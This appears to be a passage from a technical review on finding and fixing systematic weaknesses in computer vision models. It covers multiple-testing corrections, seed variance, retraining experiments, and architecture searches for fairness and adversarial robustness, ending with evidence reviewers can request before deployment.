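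The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of slices tested. For 200 slices the threshold is 0.00025, so this slice fails. It would have needed 23 errors to pass. The number of slices has to include every slice the program examined, even those it never displayed. For HiBug2's 3,666 candidates, the threshold would be about 0.000014.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it misses many real weaknesses in small slices. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted slices. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00025, the second with 0.0005, and so on. It accepts every slice up to the last one that meets its threshold. The slice with 20 errors would pass if at least seven others had smaller p-values, since the eighth threshold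 is 0.002. But slices often overlap, so eight weak slices may all reflect the same weakness.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares both procedures with α-investing, which starts with an allowance of error probability, uses some of it on each test and adds to it with each discovery. α-investing suits a search that tests the most suspicious slices first.

### Confirming on fresh images

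Another way to avoid the problem is to use the search only to propose slices, and then test the best candidate on images the search didn't use. Because this tests only one slice, the ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies. With 100 fresh images and an overall error rate of 10%, meeting that threshold takes at least 16 errors. A slice with a true error rate of 20% has an 87% chance of passing.

The measured error rate of the worst of 200 slices is usually higher than its true error rate, though. If the true rate is 15%, the chance of confirming the weakness is only 43%, and the developer would need roughly 320 images to bring that chance back to 87%. Failing to confirm a weakness on a small sample therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it.

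The fresh images should include everything that fits the description, whether or not the model gets it right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that starts from a description and tries to collect all the matching examples.

Even a proper sample can be too small. Johnson and colleagues tested whether accuracy dropped by 20 points on images matching each slice description, and they accepted as few as 15 images. If a model is 80% accurate on an object and has no weakness, a sample of 15 images will show a 20-point drop by chance about 6% of the time. Their ranking of the slice discovery programs doesn't depend on the 20-point cutoff, since it held at every cutoff up to 50 points.

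### Checking the labels

Wrong labels in the test set can make a slice look weak. If 10 of a slice's 20 errors are correct answers to mislabelled images, the slice may be no worse than average. Correcting labels removed much of the harm that researchers had attributed to random cropping. Checking the errors alone can only make the slice look better, so a fair check also covers the images the model supposedly got right and a sample from outside the slice. This takes a lot of work. Annotators for the *GH-ESD* benchmark spent 1,500 hours checking that objects fitted the slice descriptions and correcting their outlines.

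A program may also put the wrong images into the slice. Such mistakes usually make a weakness look smaller than it is, which Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for, but they can also make one appear where none exists. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in shadow and 5% of the others, whatever their skin color. If the labelling program mislabels many shadowed pedestrians as dark-skinned, the "dark skin" slice will have a high error rate even though skin color makes no difference. Having people label a sample of the slice would reveal the mislabelling.

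### Repeating the training

Errors on fresh images are enough to make a decision about one finished network. A claim about the design requires testing several copies trained with different random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues found that such copies can perform alike on ordinary images but very differently on unusual ones.

Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably detect. With n runs of each design, and standard deviations s_A and s_B between runs, it is approximately

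$$2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{n}}$$

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 varied by 0.1 points on clean images and 2.4 on pixelated ones. If two designs both vary this much, five runs of each can detect differences as small as about 0.2 points on clean images and about 4.2 on pixelated ones. Detecting a one-point difference on pixelated images would take about 90 runs of each. With very few runs, the formula somewhat underestimates the smallest detectable difference.

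Seed variation has to be measured for each combination of network and dataset. Huang trained three architectures on three datasets, 50 times each, and ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the smallest standard deviation across runs (0.13 points on CIFAR-10) and the largest (0.69 on Tiny-ImageNet). He also tried to reduce the noise by adjusting for each run's validation loss early in training. This narrowed the uncertainty by at most 9% in eight of nine comparisons when each network had 50 runs, but widened it in all nine when each had ten.

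Many published comparisons ignore seeds altogether. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, cite an estimate that 86% of medical image classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers claim an improvement that has more than a 5% chance of being false. That estimate covers only the noise from a limited number of test images. For segmentation, where a model outlines a region such as a tumor, Sanchez and colleagues add the seeds to the uncertainty in the difference between two models:

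$$SE^2=\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\,r\,s_A s_B}{n}+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2$$

In this formula, n is the number of test images, s_A and s_B measure how much each model's score varies from image to image, and r is the correlation between the two models' scores. The new terms, δ_A and δ_B, are the standard deviations between seeds. Adding test images shrinks the fraction but not δ_A or δ_B.

With the values Sanchez and colleagues treat as typical (s = 0.197, r = 0.67) and 1,000 test images, a model needs a lead of about 0.8 points for the chance of a false claim of superiority to fall below 5%. If results also vary by one point between seeds, it needs a lead of about 2.5 points. With that much seed variation, a one-point lead would have at least a 24% chance of being false, however large the test set. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a claim of superiority generally needs a difference of more than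 3 points.

That figure comes from a simulation based on seed variation in medical datasets with at most a few hundred test images. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups. The rule also applies to a comparison of two single models. Averaging five seeds of each model would divide the seed terms by five and lower the required lead in the example to about 1.3 points.

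### A controlled retraining experiment

To find the cause of a confirmed weakness, a developer can vary the model's design and retrain it on the same images and labels. A small experiment uses two architectures, two values of one hyperparameter and five seeds for each of the four combinations, for a total of 20 training runs. After each run, the developer uses the same test slice to measure the gap, which is accuracy on the other test images minus accuracy on the slice.

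The gap in run k with architecture i and setting j is then a sum of parts:

$$y_{ijk}=m+a_i+b_j+c_{ij}+e_{ijk}$$

Here, m is the average over all runs, a is the effect of the architecture, and b is the effect of the setting. The interaction, c, is what a particular combination adds beyond those two effects, and e is the variation between seeds.

Suppose the average gaps are as follows, and the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points:

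| | Mild augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 14 | 20 |
| Architecture B | 8 | 10 |

The gap averages 17 points for A and 9 for B, a difference of 8. Strong augmentation raises the average gap from 11 to 15, a difference of 4. Both differences have a standard error of about 0.9, so chance is very unlikely to explain either. The architecture accounts for 76% of the variation between the four averages, the augmentation for 19% and the interaction for 5%.

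Strong augmentation widens the gap by 6 points in A and by 2 in B. This 4-point difference is the evidence for an interaction, but it is barely distinguishable from chance. Its standard error is 1.8, twice that of the other two effects, because it compares four small groups of runs instead of two larger ones. Testing whether a weakness depends on a particular combination of choices therefore requires more seeds.

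### Reading the pattern

Clearer cases look like this, with gaps again in percentage points:

| A, mild | A, strong | B, mild | B, strong | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | The data, or something all the designs share |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 | The architecture |
| 8 | 20 | 8 | 20 | The training setting |
| 8 | 20 | 8 | 8 | An interaction |

A gap that varies widely between seeds within each combination is a sign of underspecification. The developer should also look at the two accuracies behind each gap, since a gap can shrink because the model got worse on everything else. A learning rate that suits one architecture may handicap another, so the comparison is worth repeating with each architecture's own best settings.

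An equal gap everywhere is the hardest pattern to interpret, because both architectures might share a flaw, such as the same uneven padding. To confirm that the data is at fault, the developer has to change it, such as by adding images or correcting labels, and see whether the gap closes. Failing to find a significant difference between designs also doesn't prove that they are equal. That claim needs an equivalence test, which sets a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and requires the whole plausible range of the difference to fall within it. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) draws on a public collection of one small network trained from 1,000 seeds. A companion collection covers 128 hyperparameter configurations with ten seeds each. Developers can use such collections to roughly estimate seed variation before training anything.

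Most errors on ImageNet fit the first pattern. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained variants of ResNet-18, changing one factor at a time, such as the architecture, optimizer, learning rate, seed or data order. They measured how far two networks erred on the same images with

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement by chance}}{1-\text{agreement by chance}}$$

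Agreement between two networks on which images they got right, corrected for chance, was about 0.7 whatever the researchers changed. For two networks that are each 69% accurate, the average in this study, that means both are right or both are wrong on 87% of images. Changing the architecture affected agreement hardly more than random variation in the hardware did. All 13 networks got the same 48% of images right and the same 14% wrong, and wrong labels explained only a small part of this overlap.

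When Meding and colleagues removed the images on which nearly all networks agreed, κ fell, in many cases almost to zero. Some fall was inevitable, since they had removed the cases of agreement. But the result shows how a test set full of very easy and very hard images can hide differences between designs. The same could happen in a slice, so the developer should check how many images in the slice only some of the networks get right.

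### Retraining one part of a network

A grid can show that the architecture matters without showing which part of the network to repair. In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) studied this with networks that mark shadows in aerial photographs. They trained each network on two US cities, tested it on a third, and compared it with a copy trained on the third city. The networks trained elsewhere scored 3.5 to 7.9 points lower on average, depending on the architecture, on a measure of how well the predicted and true regions overlap.

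Each network has an encoder, which turns the photograph into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a map of shadows. In one experiment, Mittal and colleagues froze the encoder, reset the decoder and retrained it on about 110 images from the third city. In the other, they froze the decoder, reset the encoder to its pretrained weights and retrained that. They measured recovery on each test image as

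$$R=\frac{\text{score after retraining}-\text{score before}}{\text{score of the local copy}-\text{score before}}$$

A value of 1 means retraining closed the whole gap, and a negative value means it made the network worse. The table gives medians, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Network | Decoder retrained | Encoder retrained |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (vision transformer) | 0.69 (0.60 to 0.74) | −0.13 (−0.27 to −0.03) |
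| MAMNet (convolutional) | 0.67 (0.63 to 0.72) | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.90) |
| OGLANet (convolutional) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.21) | 0.86 (0.80 to 0.89) |

Retraining the encoder nearly repaired OGLANet but harmed DINOv3. Mittal and colleagues attribute the harm to the close match between DINOv3's encoder and decoder. The original training had changed the encoder's weights by only about 2%, and the decoder had been trained to use that encoder's features. Resetting and retraining the encoder changed the features slightly, and the frozen decoder couldn't adjust.

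Methods meant to make networks work better in new cities had similarly uneven effects. MRFP+, which randomly alters features during training, cut DINOv3's performance loss in a new city from 7.6 to 4.9 points but raised OGLANet's from 7.9 to 14.0. Mittal and colleagues attribute this to the failure occurring in a different place in each model, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

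Retraining one part of a network can fix a weakness that may have begun in another part. MAMNet recovered when either part was retrained, so one part must have been able to compensate for the other. Mittal and colleagues say that they haven't isolated a causal mechanism. They also trained each network only once per city in the main experiment. But the decoder result held on another dataset with three new cities and three seeds. In every case, retraining the decoder improved DINOv3 and MAMNet and made OGLANet worse.

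The contrast between DINOv3 and the convolutional networks could come from DINOv3's pretraining instead of its architecture. To check, Mittal and colleagues trained four versions of MAMNet, combining two kinds of pretraining with two learning rates, with three seeds each. Retraining the encoder recovered 0.80 to 0.87 of the gap in all four, so neither factor explains DINOv3's −0.13. But DINOv3 was pretrained on over a thousand times as many images as MAMNet, so the amount of pretraining could still explain the contrast. Retraining the decoder worked much less well at the low learning rate than at the high one, possibly because 30 passes through the data were too few. A failed repair may therefore just mean that the retraining was too short.

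Mittal and colleagues also tested whether stronger color and lighting augmentation would change the gap. They decided beforehand to count a change only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between three ordinary seeds. With Phoenix as the new city, MAMNet's gap shrank by 4.2 points, which didn't count because it varied by 4.3 points between seeds alone. OGLANet's gap changed by 6.3 points, far more than the 0.24 it varied between seeds. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation, but without it both changes would have looked like successes.

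### Changing one property of the image

Counterfactual tests keep the network fixed and compare images that differ in one property. When editing images isn't practical, a developer can instead compare existing images that are similar in other respects. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) did this with 24,424 pedestrians in simulated street scenes. The pedestrians came from a fixed set of 3D figures, and a segmentation network outlined two of the figures worse than the rest. The researchers paired each pedestrian based on those two with a better-outlined one that was similar in distance, size, position and degree of occlusion, then compared how well the network's outlines overlapped the true ones.

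| Weak figure | Gap to the four best figures | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Number 9 | 0.16 to 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Number 23 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

Figure 9 had mostly appeared in harder situations, so adding more pictures of it would probably not have helped. Figure 23 remained difficult under similar conditions, and it had only half as many training examples as the best figure, so more data might help. Matching can correct only for properties that the simulator recorded. The study also excluded pedestrians that the network missed completely, which matter most for safety.

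The study tested only one network, so it can't show whether a different design would have handled figure 23 better. Finding out requires training networks with different designs on the same data, then testing them on images changed in the same way. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for making this comparison. It trains two designs many times on random subsets of the data to estimate which training images influence each prediction. It then picks out test images for which the two designs rely on different training images. A person looks for what those test images have in common, adds that feature to other images and measures how each design responds.

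| Feature added to the image | Score measured | Change with one design | Change with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | "Spider" | With augmentation: +15% | Without: +1% |
| Yellow patch | "Land bird" | No pretraining: +12% | Pretrained: −4% |
| Human face | "Land bird" | No pretraining: −1% | Pretrained: +4% |
| Window-like pattern | "Truck" | Lower learning rate: +7% | Higher: +2% |

The networks with augmentation were more accurate, at 89% compared with 81%, yet they relied more on the web. Shah and colleagues averaged over many training runs, so these differences come from the designs rather than the random seeds. But they are differences in confidence and may not cause errors. Editing images with an adversarial perturbation could make almost any two networks respond differently without showing anything about how they handle real scenes, so Shah and colleagues accept only features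 that occur naturally and that people can recognize.

If editing an image affects two designs differently, the design matters, but the test doesn't show which component is responsible. To find out, the developer has to change the component while keeping the images the same. Alsallakh and colleagues did this with a traffic-light detector, and its blind spot disappeared when they replaced the padding.

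## Can the search be changed to avoid weak models?

An ordinary search scores each candidate by average accuracy, so it may choose a model with a known weakness over one without it. Developers can change this by including accuracy on the weak slice, or under an attack, in the score. Several studies have found better models this way, but the gains often didn't extend to weaknesses the search hadn't measured.

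### Three ways to score a candidate

Suppose a search has trained five classifiers. One group of people makes up 90% of the images and another makes up 10%. The table gives their error rates in percent.

| Model | Common group | Rare group | Average over images | Equal weights | Worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 30 | 6.6 | 17 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 16 | 7.0 | 11 | 16 |
| C | 11 | 12 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 12 |
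| D | 7 | 20 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 20 |
| E | 9 | 14 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 14 |

The first approach is to keep every model that no other model dominates. If f_j(h) is the error of model h on objective j, then h′ dominates h when

$$f_j(h')\le f_j(h)\ \text{for every } j,\quad\text{and}\quad f_j(h')<f_j(h)\ \text{for at least one } j$$

B dominates D because it makes fewer errors on both groups. Nothing dominates A, B, C or E, so these four are Pareto-optimal and together form the Pareto front. The front shows how many more errors a developer has to accept on one group to reduce errors on the other, but it doesn't determine which of the four is best.

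A weighted combination does pick one:

$$\min_h\;\sum_j w_j\,f_j(h)$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this is the ordinary average, and A wins despite failing on 30% of the rare group. With equal weights, B wins. A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. E is Pareto-optimal, but no choice of weights lets it win or tie, because B or C always scores lower.

The third option is a worst-group objective, which minimizes the error R_a on whichever group a the model handles worst:

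$$\min_h\;\max_a\;R_a(h)$$

This selects C. In a test of 10,000 images, C makes 40 fewer errors than B on the rare group but 450 more on the common one. Whether C is the better choice depends on how much harm an error does, which the formula leaves out.

### Searching for fairer face recognition

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, a paper they revised in 2023, ran what they describe as the first architecture search for fairness. Their task was face identification, in which a network turns each photograph into an embedding and the system looks for the closest match in a gallery. An error occurs when the closest image shows a different person. The rank of a photograph is the number of images of other people that lie closer to it than any image of the same person, so a correct match has rank 0. Their main fairness measure, rank disparity, compares the average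 ranks of men, M, and women, W:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}\text{Rank}(x)-\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x\in W}\text{Rank}(x)\right|$$

Rank disparity depends on how often matches fail and how badly. Suppose a system misidentifies 4 of 100 men and 4 of 100 women, but the misidentified men have rank 10 and the misidentified women have rank 60. The average ranks are 0.4 and 2.4, so the disparity is 2.0 even though the error rates are equal. A few extreme failures can therefore change the measure a lot.

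Dooley and colleagues first trained 29 published architectures, including ResNets, MobileNetV3 and vision transformers, on gender-balanced parts of the celebrity photograph collections CelebA and VGGFace2. They combined each architecture with three loss functions designed for faces and with different optimizers and learning rates, for 355 training runs in total.

Among models with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2, though random variation between runs probably weakened these correlations somewhat. The most accurate models had low disparity on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA. Choosing the most accurate model is therefore an unreliable way to get a fair one. The number of parameters had no significant correlation with fairness.

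### The joint search

Dooley and colleagues built their search around the dual path network (DPN) family, because it had the lowest error and was Pareto-optimal on both datasets. A DPN repeats a block of three convolutions. Each convolution could have one of three filter sizes, with normalization before it, after it or not at all. That gives nine versions of each convolution and 9<sup>3</sup> = 729 architectures. They searched over the loss function, optimizer and learning rate at the same time, because the best settings had differed between architectures.

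To save time, the search trained candidates for as few as 25 passes through the data and gave only the promising ones up to 100. It combined error and disparity with a method called ParEGO, which minimizes

$$\max_j\,w_j f_j(h)+0.05\sum_j w_j f_j(h)$$

and changes the weights as the search proceeds. The first term lets it find compromises that a plain weighted sum overlooks. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the example above, E's larger weighted error is 5.6, compared with 6.4 for B and 6.6 for C, so E wins.

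The search produced three new networks for CelebA and one for VGGFace2. Dooley and colleagues retrained these and the best published models with three seeds each. The table gives some of the results, with the networks found by the search labelled SMAC after the search program.

| Training data | Network | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SMAC_680 | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| CelebA | SMAC_000 | 3.25% | 2.18 |
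| CelebA | SMAC_010 | 4.14% | 2.27 |
| CelebA | ArcFace, an established method | 11.30% | 4.60 |
| VGGFace2 | SMAC_301 | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | ReXNet | 4.09% | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | Swin, a vision transformer | 5.47% | 0.38 |

On CelebA's test images, the new networks dominated every published model with an error below 10%. A DPN trained with another loss function was also on the Pareto front, but its error was 13%. Some published models, such as VoVNet and DenseNet, varied widely between seeds, so a single run could have made them look much fairer or less fair than usual.

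The size of the improvement is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper lists ArcFace's error on CelebA as 4.35%, which would make the searched network's lead far smaller than in the table. On VGGFace2, DPN made slightly fewer errors than the searched network, although another table lists DPN's error as 3.98%. The evidence for a fairer model is weaker on VGGFace2 than on CelebA because the difference in disparity is only 0.04, with three seeds.

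Dooley and colleagues also combined their networks with older methods for reducing bias. One of these randomly changes some training labels in the group with higher accuracy. It lowered SMAC_000's disparity from 2.18 to 0.03. They highlight this as a 98.9% improvement over the lowest disparity among the models they had compared. But the same method raised SMAC_010's disparity from 2.27 to 5.46 and SMAC_680's from 1.96 to 4.50, so the 0.03 may be partly luck. It also increased the error of all three networks.

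The networks found by the search did well on photographs from other collections. SMAC_301 was 96.63% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, compared with 93.0% for the best DPN, and 81.43% on a version with more varied poses, compared with 72.97%. On a dataset with race labels, they were on the Pareto front for all five fairness measures, although the search had accounted only for gender.

The whole project took 88,493 GPU hours, or about ten years on a single graphics card. That total includes the 355 initial runs and the comparisons, some of which a developer reusing the method could skip.

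### Is bias inherent in architectures?

Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Their experiment supports part of this, because architectures trained on the same gender-balanced images still differed in disparity. They also cite an earlier finding that face recognition networks with random weights show the same biases as trained ones. An untrained network can't have learned a bias from training images, but the test images could still cause it, for example if photographs of one group vary more in lighting or pose.

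The search changed the layout and the training settings together, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the layout. Training settings clearly mattered, since a DPN was 93.0% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild when trained with SGD but 78.66% when trained with AdamW. Retraining SMAC_301 with the DPN's settings, and the DPN with SMAC_301's, would help separate the two effects.

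*Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such biases depend on the data. It combined ten models, four loss functions and seven test datasets in 266 configurations to classify faces as male or female. Architecture did matter, since adding layer-skipping connections to a small convolutional network raised its accuracy for women and lowered it for men. However, the same model could be more accurate for men on one gender-balanced dataset of well-known people and more accurate for women on another.

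If a bias were a fixed property of the architecture, its direction shouldn't change with the test photographs. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a different task from face identification, so their results don't contradict the differences that Dooley and colleagues measured, but they are evidence against calling the bias "inherent". *Faces of Fairness* also concludes that fairness in facial expression recognition depends on both the model's design and the training data. A safer conclusion is that some architectures produce smaller gaps than others on a given dataset, which is still a good reason to search for them.

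### Adding robustness to the search

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Neural Architecture Search*, added a penalty to the DARTS objective:

$$\min_\alpha\;L_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)+\lambda\,\max_{x'}\,d\big(m(x'),m(x)\big)$$

Here m is the search network, x′ is an altered copy of image x within the perturbation limit, and d measures how much the output changes. A larger λ gives more weight to robustness, and they set λ to 1. The same penalty applies when the search adjusts the filter weights. Finding the worst x′ takes a ten-step attack each time, so they also tried a version that needs less computation by replacing x′ with random noise.

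| Search | Cost in GPU days | Test error, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under 20-step attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 0.4 to 1 | 2.76% to 3.00% | 85.17% | 50.45% |
| With attack | 4.3 | 2.65% | 86.30% | 52.65% |
| With random noise | 0.5 | 2.60% | 85.42% | 47.52% |

The search with the attack improved robustness by 2.2 points without lowering clean accuracy, but it took several times as much computation. The search with random noise took less computation, but its network was less robust than the one from DARTS, so noise seems to be a poor substitute for an attack in the score. The robustness figures don't include variation between training runs, so a difference of two points is only modest evidence.

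When they used ordinary training, Zhu and colleagues tested the networks only with a one-step attack, which can greatly overstate robustness. Even on that test, the network found by P-DARTS, a search method without the robustness penalty, did slightly better than both of theirs.

Adversarial training makes it hard to tell how much a network's layout contributes to its robustness. *NERO-Net* tries to isolate that contribution by training every candidate on ordinary images. Its search repeatedly makes random changes to a network and keeps the best result, which it judges by

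$$F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,C\,A}{C+\beta^2 A}$$

C is clean accuracy, and A is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under a one-step attack. With β = 4, the score gives more weight to clean accuracy. The best candidate had C = 0.875 and A = 0.333, for a score of about 0.80. Raising C by 0.1 would have added about 0.08 to that score, compared with about 0.03 for the same increase in A.

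Valentim and colleagues deliberately used a weak attack because a stronger one would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them. They also had to exclude networks that gave almost every image the same label. Such a network classifies few images correctly, but an attack rarely changes its label for those images, so A can be very high. A search may select networks that benefit from this kind of flaw in its score, even if its designers didn't notice the flaw.

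The search started from NSGA-Net, a network found by an earlier search. It ran five times, with 400 candidates per run and at most 30 minutes of training per candidate. The table compares NSGA-Net with the network the new search found, after full training and averaged over ten seeds. The accuracies under attack count only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
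|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Ordinary training, one-step attack | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial training, strong attacks, limit on each color value | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial training, strong attacks, limit on total change | 60.79% | 70.98% |

After ordinary training, NERO-Net did about 8 points better than NSGA-Net under the one-step attack and 2 points worse on clean images, but both failed under a 20-step attack. After adversarial training, NERO-Net was less robust than its starting point under the kind of limit used in the search, though more robust under the other. It also had 26.7 million parameters, eight times as many as NSGA-Net, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of layer arrangement from that of network size. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network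 needed a different training recipe.

### Tuning against two kinds of attack

Developers can also keep the architecture and search only the training settings. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) did this to defend against two kinds of attacker who can't see the network's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs a perturbation on substitute models and hopes that it also fools the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends up to 500 altered images to the target and uses its outputs to improve the perturbation.

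The learning rate had opposite effects on transfer and query attacks. Lowering it makes the loss less smooth, so a perturbation designed on a smooth substitute model is less likely to work. But a less smooth loss can also mean that a smaller change can cause an error, which helps the query attacker. Whether smoothness protects a network may therefore depend on the attack, which could partly explain why studies of searched networks disagreed about its effect.

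To balance the two, Zimmer and Karame looked for settings λ that did well on a pair of objectives:

$$\max_\lambda\;\Big(\text{clean accuracy},\;\min\big(\text{accuracy under transfer},\ \text{accuracy under queries}\big)\Big)$$

The second objective works like a worst-group objective, with attacks in place of groups. The search covered 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and momentum (how much of the previous update carries over to the next). The table shows results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

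| Training | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate lowered to 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Tuned for both attacks | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning made the model much more robust to transfer attacks and slightly more robust to query attacks, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 8 points. The paper reports a 5-point loss because it compares the tuned model with an average over many settings. Averaging the outputs of seven tuned networks worked better, with accuracy of 90% on clean images, 47% under transfer attacks and 46% under query attacks, but it requires running all seven networks.

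Adversarial training produced much more robustness than tuning a single network, with nearly the same clean accuracy, but it took up to 40 GPU hours per model. The tuned models needed 41 passes through the data on average, compared with 186 for the default settings, not counting the 100 configurations the search tried. Once a developer knows good settings, though, training another model with them takes little compute.

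### Choosing a model that serves both groups

The NH-Fair benchmark applies a similar idea after training, when a developer has many finished models and must choose one. Tan and colleagues record the best accuracy u_a that any candidate reached on each group a. No single model may reach all of these values, but they give a target. The rule picks the model closest to it:

$$\min_h\;\sqrt{\sum_a\big(u_a-\text{acc}_a(h)\big)^2}$$

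The target combines the best accuracy that any of the five invented classifiers reaches on each group: 96% on the common group and 88% on the rare one. B, at 94% and 84%, is 4.5 points from the target, compared with 5.4 for E, 7 for C and 18 for A, so the rule selects B. Both groups count equally regardless of size, but a small gain on one doesn't make up for a large loss on the other.

In NH-Fair, choosing ordinary models this way instead of by overall performance narrowed the gap between groups in five of seven datasets and left it unchanged in the other two. On Facet, the gap fell from 4.89 to 4.31 points, and accuracy fell from 67.90% to 67.55%. The largest change was on the skin lesion dataset HAM10000, where the gap fell from 5.30 to 4.11 points, but repeated runs on that dataset vary by more than this difference. The rule takes almost no extra work if the developer has already trained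 the candidates and has group labels.

Tan and colleagues then use the chosen model, h₀, as a baseline for specialized fairness methods. A new model h passes their no-harm test if its error R_a is no higher than the baseline's for any group:

$$R_a(h)\le R_a(h_0)\quad\text{for every group } a$$

If several models pass the test, they take the one with the smallest gap. If none pass, they look for a model that narrows the gap by helping the worse-served group, even though it harms the other. With B as the baseline, C fails because it gains 4 points on the rare group but loses 5 on the common one. The test rules out models that narrow the gap only by doing worse on the better-served group.

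### Overfitting the validation groups

Passing the no-harm test on validation images doesn't guarantee passing it on new ones. Retraining only the final layer on balanced data passed on the validation images of all seven datasets, but on the test images of only two. RandAugment passed on both the validation and test images of all seven. Across all methods, the validation result held up on the test images in only slightly more than half of cases.

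Small groups make this problem worse. If 100 candidates were all 80% accurate on a group with 200 validation images, and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 87% by luck. The real inflation is smaller because all the candidates are scored on the same images, but a search for the best worst-group accuracy still favors lucky scores. The developer should check the winner on fresh images from each group.

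### Weaknesses outside the score

All of these searches need someone to name the groups or attacks in advance, and searches for fairness also need group labels. Dooley and colleagues had two gender labels per dataset. A developer who wants to protect combinations, such as older women with dark skin, needs more labels and has fewer images per group. Labels from another model can help, but *Faces of Fairness*, which estimated demographic attributes automatically, warns against relying on the exact size of the biases it measured.

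A search that reduces one accuracy gap may leave another large. When Dooley and colleagues tested their networks on four age groups, SMAC_301's accuracy differed by up to 18.8 points between groups. This gap was smaller than the 21.1 to 28.9 points of the published models, but still very large. SMAC_000 and SMAC_010 were about equally accurate on this dataset, yet their age gaps were 19.6 and 26.5 points. A search that measured only gender gaps could not select for the smaller age gap.

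Which network looks fairer also depends on the measure. Dooley and colleagues compared their network with one found by another search method, NSGA-II. The NSGA-II network made 3.6 times as many errors but divided them more evenly between men and women. Dooley's network was fairer by rank disparity, but the NSGA-II network was fairer by the ratio of error rates. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that most studies give each group its own cutoff for declaring a match, instead of comparing groups at the single cutoff a system would use. Rank disparity uses no cutoff, so a network with low rank disparity could still wrongly match one group more often in use.

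A search that treats every known weakness as a separate objective may rule out very few networks. In NAS-Bench-201, the rankings of networks under 15 common corruptions were mostly uncorrelated. If they were fully independent, a given network would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of beating another on all 15. Among 300 candidates, fewer than 1% would then be beaten on all 15 by another network, and the rest would form the Pareto front. The developer would have to decide which weaknesses matter most, or set a minimum accuracy for each.

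Tan and colleagues warn that developers could tune a model to perform well on the reported groups but badly on untested ones. This can happen unintentionally. One precaution is to keep some slices out of the search and test the selected model on them. If it does worse there than the model it would replace, the search may have shifted the weakness to those slices rather than removed it.

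## What should be shown before a vision model is deployed?

A developer can test the chosen model on slices that played no part in the search, but someone else, such as a regulator, a hospital or a carmaker's safety team, often has to decide whether the result is good enough. These reviewers rarely train networks themselves, so they depend on what the developer measured and wrote down.

### What a reviewer can ask for

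The developer should state the operating conditions and the slices within them, such as small pedestrians on unlit roads. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that image collections rarely come with labels for these slices, so someone may have to add them first.

Each slice then needs a minimum score, which the developer should set before seeing any test results. Otherwise the developer could choose a score just below whatever the model achieved. The minimum should depend on how much harm an error does and allow for uncertainty in the test result. If a model gets 95 of 100 images in a slice right, its true error rate could still be as high as 10.2% at 95% confidence, so the test doesn't show that the rate is below 10%.

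Users receive only one trained network, but results for several seeds show whether the training procedure reliably produces good ones, which matters when the developer retrains the model. Five seeds can expose a very unreliable procedure but can't prove that one is reliable. Even if all five networks pass, the procedure could still fail about 45% of the time, because a procedure with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of producing five passes (0.55<sup>5</sup>).

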